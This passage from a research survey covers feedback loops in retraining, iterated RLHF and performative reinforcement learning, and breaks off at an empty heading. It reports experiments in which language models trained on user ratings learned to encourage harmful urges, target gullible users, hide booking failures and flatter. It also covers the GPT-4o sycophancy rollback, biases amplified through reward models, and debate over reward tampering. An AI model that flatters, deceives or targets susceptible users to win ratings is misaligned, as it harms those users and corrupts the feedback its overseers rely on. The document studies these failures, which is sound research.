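However, the optimal model can be less truthful than the one retraining produces. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that on days marked $X=1$ the model forecasts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the true probability is $0.7+0.25\,\theta$. Heads and tails swap roles on days marked $X=-1$. Myopic retraining, which ignores the forecast's effect on the coin, settles at $\theta\approx0.27$. On $X=1$ days, the model then forecasts heads at 77%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. A foresighted objective, which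 accounts for that effect, favors $\theta=0.4$, where the model forecasts 90% but the coin lands heads only 80% of the time. The second model has a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin easier to predict.

For cases where the influence is too strong for the theorem to apply, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, with weight $\delta$. In the video example, this divides every update by $1+\delta$. With feedback of 1.5 and $\delta=1$, each update moves the prediction from $f$ to $(2+1.5f)/2$, so it settles at 4 instead of growing without limit. Hardt proves that suitably penalised retraining converges to a multiple of the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the site ends up ranking videos by quality.

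If feedback varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong. Hardt's formula for the resting point is $s/(1+\delta-b)$, where $s$ is a video's stable signal and $b$ its feedback. With a penalty of $\delta=1$, a video with a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 1.33, while a worse one with a signal of 1.5 and feedback of 1.5 settles at 3. The penalty makes the loop stable, but the site ranks the worse video higher because its audience responds more to promotion.

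Another line of work replaces the single model with a random mixture. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that standard online learning methods reach a stable mixture without any limit on the model's influence. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out, however, that the number of models the developer must deploy grows polynomially with the precision required. This weaker form of stability doesn't guarantee a good model either.

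### Neural networks and policies

Neural networks violate the convexity assumption here, as they do in Gauthier and colleagues' derivation, because very different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by stating the conditions in terms of the predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produces it. If the data respond smoothly enough to the predictions, retraining converges to a stable classifier, or near one if the set of functions the network can represent isn't convex.

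In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter assumption about the data. Every model must produce the same range of examples, and no model may make any kind of example vastly rarer than another model does. A loan classifier that nudges applicants to adjust their forms may well satisfy this assumption, but a policy that almost stops giving short answers does not.

In reinforcement learning, both the rewards and the environment's behaviour may depend on the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines stable and optimal policies much as before and gives an example in which the optimal policy earns more reward than the stable one. It also proves that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective leads to a stable policy, under assumptions about how the environment responds.

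Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, aim for the optimal policy directly. The gradient of the policy's total return $V$ becomes

$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The advantage $A_t$ is how much better action $a_t$ is than the policy's average action in that state. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second accounts for the policy's effect on $P_\theta$, the probabilities of moving between states, and the third for its effect on the reward function. If only the reward function depends on the policy, as in RLHF with a retrained reward model, the third term corresponds to Gauthier and colleagues' steering term.

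In a small grid world, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, or about 11 with a regulariser. A method designed to find stable policies settled on a policy that changed by less than $10^{-14}$ from round to round, but its average return stayed near 0. A second stability-seeking method, which reuses data from earlier deployments, did not improve notably either.

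The new method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Even in the most favourable case Basu and colleagues analyse, it allows a remaining error of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This is half the difference between the best and worst returns any policy could get. To use the method, a developer must also know how the environment's rewards and transitions respond to the policy. When the raters are human, that response is what the developer is least likely to know.

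### Four rounds of RLHF

The value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure for a language model and its raters, so for iterated RLHF the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, which answered 1,000 instructions twice in each round. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each round, they optimised the policy for 6,000 steps against a much smaller reward model, and they repeated most variants with eight random seeds.

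Overoptimisation shrank in these runs, which shows that retraining can correct errors, but most variants gained little after the third round. As the small reward model came to agree with the fixed judge, it learned less from each new batch of comparisons.

The averages hide some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores from the two reward models. In every round, the distributions grew more alike while the policy's answers came to resemble those in the latest comparisons, then diverged again once the policy moved beyond them. Optimisation still pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model had not learned to score.

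The advantage of pooling the comparisons from all rounds was clearest at moderate distances from the starting policy. This advantage seems to come more from the amount of data than from any special value in old answers. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as a single batch, and a mixed sample from all rounds, limited to the size of one batch, was only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Merging the reward models from different rounds was a poor substitute for pooling when the models had 70 million parameters, but with 160 million, averaging their scores worked almost as well as pooling.

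Restarting the policy each round helped for a different reason. A corrected reward model doesn't undo what the policy learned from the faulty one. Policies that carried on from the previous round had also lost much of the variety in their answers, so later training had few alternatives to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's starting policy and its final policy. These policies improved steadily but never performed as well as the restarted ones, and the runs with the worst early overoptimisation didn't recover.

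These results are optimistic because the judge was fixed. It gave the same verdict on the same pair of answers in every round, whatever the policy had generated in the meantime.

### When honest comparisons lead to collapse or cycles

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons between answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) analyses what happens when they do this repeatedly. It assumes that the raters' preferences are fixed, so the policy affects its training only through the answers they compare and the reference policy that the next round stays close to.

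Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. With a method called Identity Preference Optimization, one round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(k\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big).$$

The number $k$ is the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger $k$ makes the update more aggressive. Raters see answers drawn from the distribution $\mu_t$, with a fraction $\lambda$ coming from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the reference policy follows the current one. At $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and at $\alpha=1$ the penalty only keeps each round's policy close to the previous round's.

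Suppose there are two answers, raters prefer the first 55% of the time, and the original reference policy gives each answer half the time. With $k=1$, each round keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the first answer's log-odds from the previous round and adds 0.05, so the log-odds approach $0.05/(1-\alpha)$.

| How far the reference follows the policy ($\alpha$) | Long-run share of the first answer |
|---|---|
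| 0 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% |

Updating the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty far more than a single round would suggest. At $\alpha=0.99$, the penalty is effectively a hundred times weaker, even though the policy barely moves in one round.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences that follow a consistent ranking and grow no weaker as two answers get further apart in it. At $\alpha=1$, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked answer. For smaller $\alpha$, it gets closer to this as $k\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows. Raters do prefer that answer, so the collapse isn't exactly an error. But the policy stops giving the answer that 45% of them preferred, and if the 55% majority came from sampling error or a shared bias, the same process turns a slight preference for the wrong answer into a near certainty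 of giving it.

A different failure arises when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Different raters may care about different qualities, so that most prefer a concise answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the concise one. No set of scores can represent this. Chen and colleagues consider three answers, each of which beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$. The balanced policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, is unstable if

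$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2k^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

A policy that starts near the balanced one then circles it without settling. The policy shifts towards whichever answer beats its current most likely answer, and that shift makes yet another answer the best response.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any start, whatever the preferences are:

$$\alpha+\frac{k\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert_2<1,$$

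where $P-\tfrac12$ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry, and the norm measures how far the preferences are from even odds. There is a wide gap between the two conditions. If each answer beats the next 80% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all the answers come from the current policy, convergence is certain for $k$ below about 1.9 and the balanced policy is unstable for $k$ above 5. Between those values, neither result shows whether every starting point leads to a stable outcome.

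To test the formulas, Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four answers to each prompt. They ran the equations for 3,000 rounds on 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking of the kind described above. Raising either $\alpha$ or the product $k\lambda$ made the oscillations larger in the first group and the policies more extreme in the second. They did not train any language models. They also compared each pair of answers on one randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles more likely than if a rater weighed all the qualities together. Even so, matrices with a consistent ranking outnumbered those with cycles by about forty to one, so gradual concentration looks like the more common risk.

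### Learning from outputs that pass a check

Companies also retrain models on their predecessors' outputs without planning to. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that the training data for GPT-3.5 included text that people had written with GPT-3 and posted online. People tend to share the outputs that worked, so the next model learns from outputs that are better than average.

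The researchers imitated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing Mars rovers, and pushing boxes around a warehouse. The model tried 1,000 tasks of each kind, and a checker discarded the attempts that failed. The researchers added the successful attempts to those from all earlier generations, kept only the shortest plan for each task, and trained the next generation on the result.

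After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the rovers and 196% for the boxes, averaged over three runs. The training plans came from the same tasks used for testing, so part of the gain may come from memorization. But later generations also found longer plans. In the blocks puzzle, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while many in the fifth generation had up to 35.

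Corrêa and colleagues repeated the blocks experiment without discarding the failed attempts:

| Generation | Tasks solved with curation | Tasks solved without curation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

The uncurated model improved a little at first, probably because it learned the format of the puzzles through practice. It then levelled off, even though its last generation trained on 4,017 attempts, compared with only 356 for its curated counterpart.

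Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on the attempts that pass moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Curation is therefore an outer loop, like the selection processes that Krueger and colleagues studied. The experiment implicitly rewarded correct plans. When users do the selecting, the reward is whatever makes them keep or share an output, and no developer has written it down or inspected it. The paper's safety warning is based on this implicit reward. That reward could work against the model's safety training, and any selection bias could accumulate over generations.

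Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs, without selection or fresh data, tends to degrade it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this *model collapse* in 2024. Rare kinds of output disappear first. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time and the next model learns from 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that the samples include no such answer. Later generations would then have no examples from which to relearn it. Hardt cites studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised such loops. In the planning puzzles, Corrêa and colleagues saw no clear signs of collapse in up to ten generations, but they don't know whether curation prevents it or only delays it.

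### Information from outside and limits on movement

Fresh honest labels and a reliable checker add information that the policy didn't produce, while retained data and a fixed reference policy mostly limit how far the system moves in one round. Neither kind of safeguard can replace the other. In Chen and colleagues' equations, the policy can cycle even with perfectly consistent raters if nothing ties it to a fixed reference. Hardt's penalty makes the video site settle on a ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong.

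Retraining on data kept from earlier rounds can correct some errors and compound others. Old comparisons still contain valid judgements about answers that the policy has stopped giving, which is probably why keeping all of them helped in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that combining data from earlier rounds also helps retraining reach a stable point, and does so faster than any method of its class can guarantee from the latest data alone. But old data are useful only while the old judgements remain right, which is less certain when people have had good reasons to change their minds.

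Curation helps only if the standard for choosing outputs stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick their favourite from several outputs while their tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. If the system trains only on the favourites, a single kind of output can take over completely, and users come to prefer it. Any kind of output can take over, regardless of its merits, if it starts with a large enough share of the outputs and users' initial tastes are close enough to it.

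Wei and colleagues prove that if enough fixed reference data is mixed into every round, the system and its users converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. The proof requires a lot of reference data. For moderately selective users, the bound guarantees convergence only if the users' favourites make up less than 1% of the training data. Less reference data may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less.

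The planning checker and Wei and colleagues' users both determine which outputs the next model learns from. But the users come to like what they see most, whereas the checker rejects invalid plans no matter how many the model has produced. Wolf and colleagues' judge, Chen and colleagues' raters and the planning checker were all fixed in advance, so the encouraging results of retraining come from settings in which the policy could not change the standard.

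## What happened when raters and users could be swayed

A reply may change people's beliefs, mood or plans before they rate it, and their rating then reflects those changes too. This could not happen in the retraining experiments because their judges were fixed.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In each round, another language model played the user in conversations with the current model and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual good or bad examples instead of paired comparisons.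 Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or a table, which fails because of an error the user can't see | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
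| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful | The user trying it, because the pleasant experience raises later ratings | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

Training counted only the ratings within one conversation of one or two exchanges, and left out what happened to the user later. A model also couldn't gain by influencing users in one round to get better ratings in the next, because no two conversations began from the same situation. Therapy talk and politics had only one exchange, so training was myopic in every sense, yet the models still learned to encourage violence and theft. Action advice had two exchanges, and the researchers averaged the ratings over both and trained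 on both replies. A first reply that nudged the user into gambling therefore got credit for the user's good mood afterwards.

At first, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users resistant. The assistant saw short profiles that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

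The model also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles didn't label them gullible. In another test, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the susceptible users faster than when they were labelled gullible, perhaps because that label had made it more careful. When even the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

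Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, but the harmful training had barely affected those scores. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the harmfully trained model scored the same as the original.

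The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written constitution, a five-point harm scale, and reusing the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming success and instead raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter often let this through, although it had been told that the user couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deception.

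The experiments don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The booking tool always failed and the harmful actions always turned out pleasant, and Williams and colleagues call both conditions unrealistic. But if such users exist, ordinary training can lead a model to find them, even if no one intends it to.

### The GPT-4o version that users preferred

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as part of the reward. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Training therefore counted users' immediate approval and left out most of what came later.

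According to OpenAI's longer account, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' positive response. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so any flattery that won users over in training would also win them over in the trial.

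Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI gave the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to trial users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking, but the company went with the trial results.

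This selection was an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues warned about. A daily return rate can reward a version for how it affects users from one day to the next, even if each training update ignored that effect. People also return to a product because it is useful, so the return rate alone can't show why they came back.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about personality or deception block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would penalise flattery that users later regret. But a chatbot can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what its users want.

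The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and said they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The complaints would make sense if months of flattery had changed people's standards, but they could equally have come from people who had always liked flattery and had now lost it.

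Sycophancy tests may also miss what users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same products in the chat app and through the programming interface that developers use. It reports rates of moral sycophancy, which broadly means endorsing whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes. For ChatGPT-5.3, the rate was about 20% through the programming interface and 45% in the app. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was higher through the interface, at 82%, than in the app, at 43%.

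### Hearts, thumbs and false beliefs

Meta ran a more controlled test on its chatbot's users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gave the heart signal a different weight in each of three versions of the chatbot. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

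| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often when they were warmly ending a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Training took into account the predicted reaction to a message but not whether the user still needed something.

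Users gave more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, so the model hadn't merely exploited errors in the reward model. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues can't tell from the hearts how much of the gain came from better conversations and how much from warm goodbyes that prompted users to give a heart.

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to showing that misled people give misleading ratings. It applied an automated classifier to more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice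 against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to give lower ratings when they have noticed harm, and higher ratings in some cases where they haven't.

This comparison doesn't prove that the assistant's influence raised the ratings. People who already held a false belief may have looked for agreement and rated it generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use.

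*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic answers weakened people's prosocial intentions, yet people rated those answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the answers that weakened prosocial intentions.

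A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers may not inherit the full bias of raw ratings. *Who's in Charge?* used a standard Anthropic model of this kind to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither amplified the problem nor corrected it.

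Feedback training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found it in models trained only to predict text, although a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the finding. If a model is already sycophantic, training on ratings can amplify the tendency.

### A bias that comes with better answers

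Careful and honest raters can still pass on a bias they don't share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing "can you". About half the answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

They then ran ordinary RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each comparison paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When 20 people judged answers to about 1,000 prompts in the same way, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word "AI" itself, since it preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time when the two answers had similar content.

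But a comparison records only which answer won, not why. The reward model trained on these comparisons gave the higher score to the answer mentioning AI in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. When the researchers trained the policy against this reward model, the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Training directly on the comparisons had the same result. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. Nine other biases tested this way, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation, all increased too.

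The bias also grew when Hahm and colleagues picked answers with four outside reward models that had not been trained on this policy's comparisons and favored answers without the keyword. The policy's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI, so selecting for quality also selected for the keyword.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result that explains this. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference policy's answers to a prompt have some trait. If training finds the exact optimum of the usual objective, with weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty, the share changes by

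$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers with the trait, and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. The trait becomes more common whenever $m_1 > m_0$, whatever the reason for the higher scores. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait and each scores one point more than the others. With $\beta=1$, the share rises to 40%, and with $\beta=0.25$ it rises to 93%. Hahm and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, with $\beta=0.001$. If the reference policy never gives answers with the trait, $q$ is zero and this kind of training can't produce them.

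Shapira and colleagues apply the result to sycophancy, where the trait is agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters tend to favour agreement, the reward model can learn to favour it too, and optimisation then amplifies the trait. This can happen with a fixed reward model, which the policy doesn't influence.

Hahm and colleagues tested how much harm the skewed comparisons do by themselves, using two other policies whose better answers weren't more likely to mention AI. They fitted a new reward model for each policy on the same comparisons and trained the policy against it. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so reward models fitted to comparisons of one policy's outputs had biased other policies. The rise was much smaller than in the original policy, which suggests that much of the main result came from the link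 between quality and keyword in that policy's own answers.

The quality gap in the main experiment was extreme, because the researchers produced the poor answers by instructing a model to tell users to do harmful things without warning them of the consequences. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When they were equally good, their share didn't rise. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training.

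Iterated RLHF eventually reduced the bias. The researchers ran five rounds, restarting the policy each time and keeping all the earlier comparisons. The bias climbed rapidly for three rounds. By then nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the latest comparisons were mostly between two biased answers and no longer taught the reward model to prefer the keyword. In the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the answers. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features had a similar trade-off, keeping the bias to 59% and 67% but producing policies that beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. A third design achieved a win rate above 90%, but its bias reached 100%.

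### Whether to call it tampering

Williams and colleagues prefer to call their results "feedback gaming", which means exploiting an existing weakness. They think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes to their values. They concede that some of their settings could mathematically count as either.

Hahm and colleagues do use the word, but they distinguish their case from earlier ones in which a system changes its reward function to get more reward. Their policy didn't need information that it was in training. The comparisons were complete before the policy's update began, and the update gave the policy no credit for having skewed them.

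If tampering means influence that breaks the link between the evaluator's scores and the intended task, it can happen without an incentive. The changed reward model then counts as tampering, because it learned to favour a keyword that the judge disliked. Picking answers with the outside reward models doesn't count, because those models never changed. The false booking confirmation is closer to the fake diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid world, because the user's standards stay the same and only the evidence is false. Action advice is the clearest case in which removing an incentive could help, because training rewards the assistant for changing the user's experience in a way that raises later ratings.

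The word can mislead if readers take it to mean that a motive must be found and removed. Hahm and colleagues' first round of training was already myopic, as proponents of ignoring influence recommend, and it contained no incentive to skew the comparisons.

### Credit for the swayed rating

A myopic update holds the evaluator fixed. When the evaluator is a person, this means holding fixed the way they respond to a reply, which includes being flattered or deceived by it. Suppose a user would give a plain answer 6 out of 10. A flattering answer deserves 5, but it puts the user in a good mood, so they add 2 points and give it 7. The update compares 6 with 7 and makes flattery more likely, whether or not the good mood lasts until the next conversation.

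The same thing happened in the single-exchange therapy conversations. Training did not reward replies for any later change in the users, but it rewarded each reply according to a rating that the reply had helped to produce. Decoupled feedback would not cancel the effect of flattery that raised only its own rating, just as it would not for other self-aggrandising actions.

Leaving future influence out of the objective therefore didn't protect against manipulation when an output got credit for the rating it had swayed. Protection would require a judgement that the output couldn't sway, such as one from somebody other than the user it addressed. Williams and colleagues tried this with a filter, which worked only where it could recognise the manipulation.

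## Does foresight correct the evaluator or manipulate it?

A foresighted update gives the policy credit for how its answers will change the reward model at the next retraining. Gauthier and colleagues want this credit because it steers the policy away from answers that the reward model overrates. Everitt and colleagues want to remove such credit because a policy that gains by changing its evaluator has an incentive to tamper with it. The credit comes from a single term in the gradient, and its effect depends mostly on whether the raters' labels are honest.

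### The same term under two names

In iterated RLHF, the policy's parameters $\theta$ affect the score $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$ in two ways. They determine how well the answers score under the current reward model, which is the effect the ordinary policy gradient measures. They also determine which reward model $\phi^*$ retraining produces, and the steering term measures how that changes the score.

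The causal test for a tampering incentive checks whether a path runs from the policy's decision through the evaluator to the score. The steering term is the slope of the score along that path, so removing the path from the objective is the same as dropping the term from the gradient.

Ordinary iterated RLHF drops the term, so it already ignores changes to the evaluator in Everitt and colleagues' sense. If the reward model also meets their conditions (its parameters affect the world only through the policy, and it doesn't score its own future parameters), the policy has no incentive to influence it. But the policy and reward model can collapse together, as in Gauthier and colleagues' proof. The two results are compatible because the first is about the incentives in a single update and the second is about the outcome of many rounds of updating and retraining.

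Whether an influence counts as tampering also depends on what the designers intended. In iterated RLHF, the steering term can include both supplying answers for raters to judge, which the designers intend, and swaying the raters, which they don't.

Gauthier and colleagues' paper supports both readings. It describes an optimal foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting, but also notes that the exact term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. In its discussion of related work, it calls sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model in this way. This description fits a foresighted policy better than a myopic one, which gets no credit for steering.

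Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, find a similar split in the decisions of a firm that predicts people's behaviour. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on the data that people produce under model $\phi$. If the firm replaces $\phi$ with $\theta$, its new loss is

$$R(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{R(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{R(\theta,\theta)-R(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

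The firm can reduce the first part by fitting its existing data better, and the second by changing people so that they become easier to predict. For example, a video platform could reward creators for making all their videos alike, or recommend addictive content to viewers.

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change that any action available to it could cause in people's data. They prove that this power limits what the firm can gain by steering. If no action changes the data much, a model's loss on the existing data is close to its loss after release, so the model that fits best now will still be nearly the best after release. In their theoretical model, competition reduces this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none.

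The same reasoning should apply to a reward model. When developers keep all the old comparisons, the policy has little power over the reward model, so foresight can do little to correct or manipulate it.

### What a foresighted policy maximises

Let $m(x,y)$ be the average mark that raters give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $U(x,y)$ be its true quality. Suppose the developers fit the reward model to marks on the policy's latest answers by minimising the squared error. Suppose also that the reward model contains a constant $c$, which shifts all scores equally and which the developers do not penalise. At the best fit, changing $c$ slightly cannot reduce the error, so

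$$0=\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\,\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(r_{\phi^*}(x,y)-m(x,y)\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E\big[r_{\phi^*}(x,y)-m(x,y)\big].$$

The refitted reward model may misjudge every single answer, but it is right on average about the policy's answers. The foresighted objective is therefore

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[m(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

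The reward model no longer appears in the objective, so a fully foresighted policy maximises the raters' average mark minus the KL penalty, just as if the raters had marked every answer themselves. This means it maximises true quality $U$ minus the penalty if the marks equal $U$, but if the marks contain a bias $b$, so that $m=U+b$, it maximises $U+b$ minus the penalty.

In practice, the condition holds only approximately. If developers keep old answers in the training data, the reward model's errors average to zero over the mix of old and new answers rather than over the policy's latest answers. If the reward model is trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change its predictions, so the nearest equivalent condition is that it correctly predicts, on average, how often raters prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer.

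Honest labels are the harder requirement, because RLHF policies can learn to exploit biases in human judgement (*The Policy Cliff*, 2025). Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest what foresight might do with biased raters. Their models trained directly on simulated users' ratings and, by maximising something close to the average rating, learned to encourage harmful urges.

The standard definition of an optimal policy doesn't exclude such behaviour. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks the policy with the highest return under the reward function and environment that the policy brings about. A policy that makes its raters more generous could be optimal by this standard, as the exaggerated forecast was in Perdomo and colleagues' coin example.

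### Correction and bias in one formula

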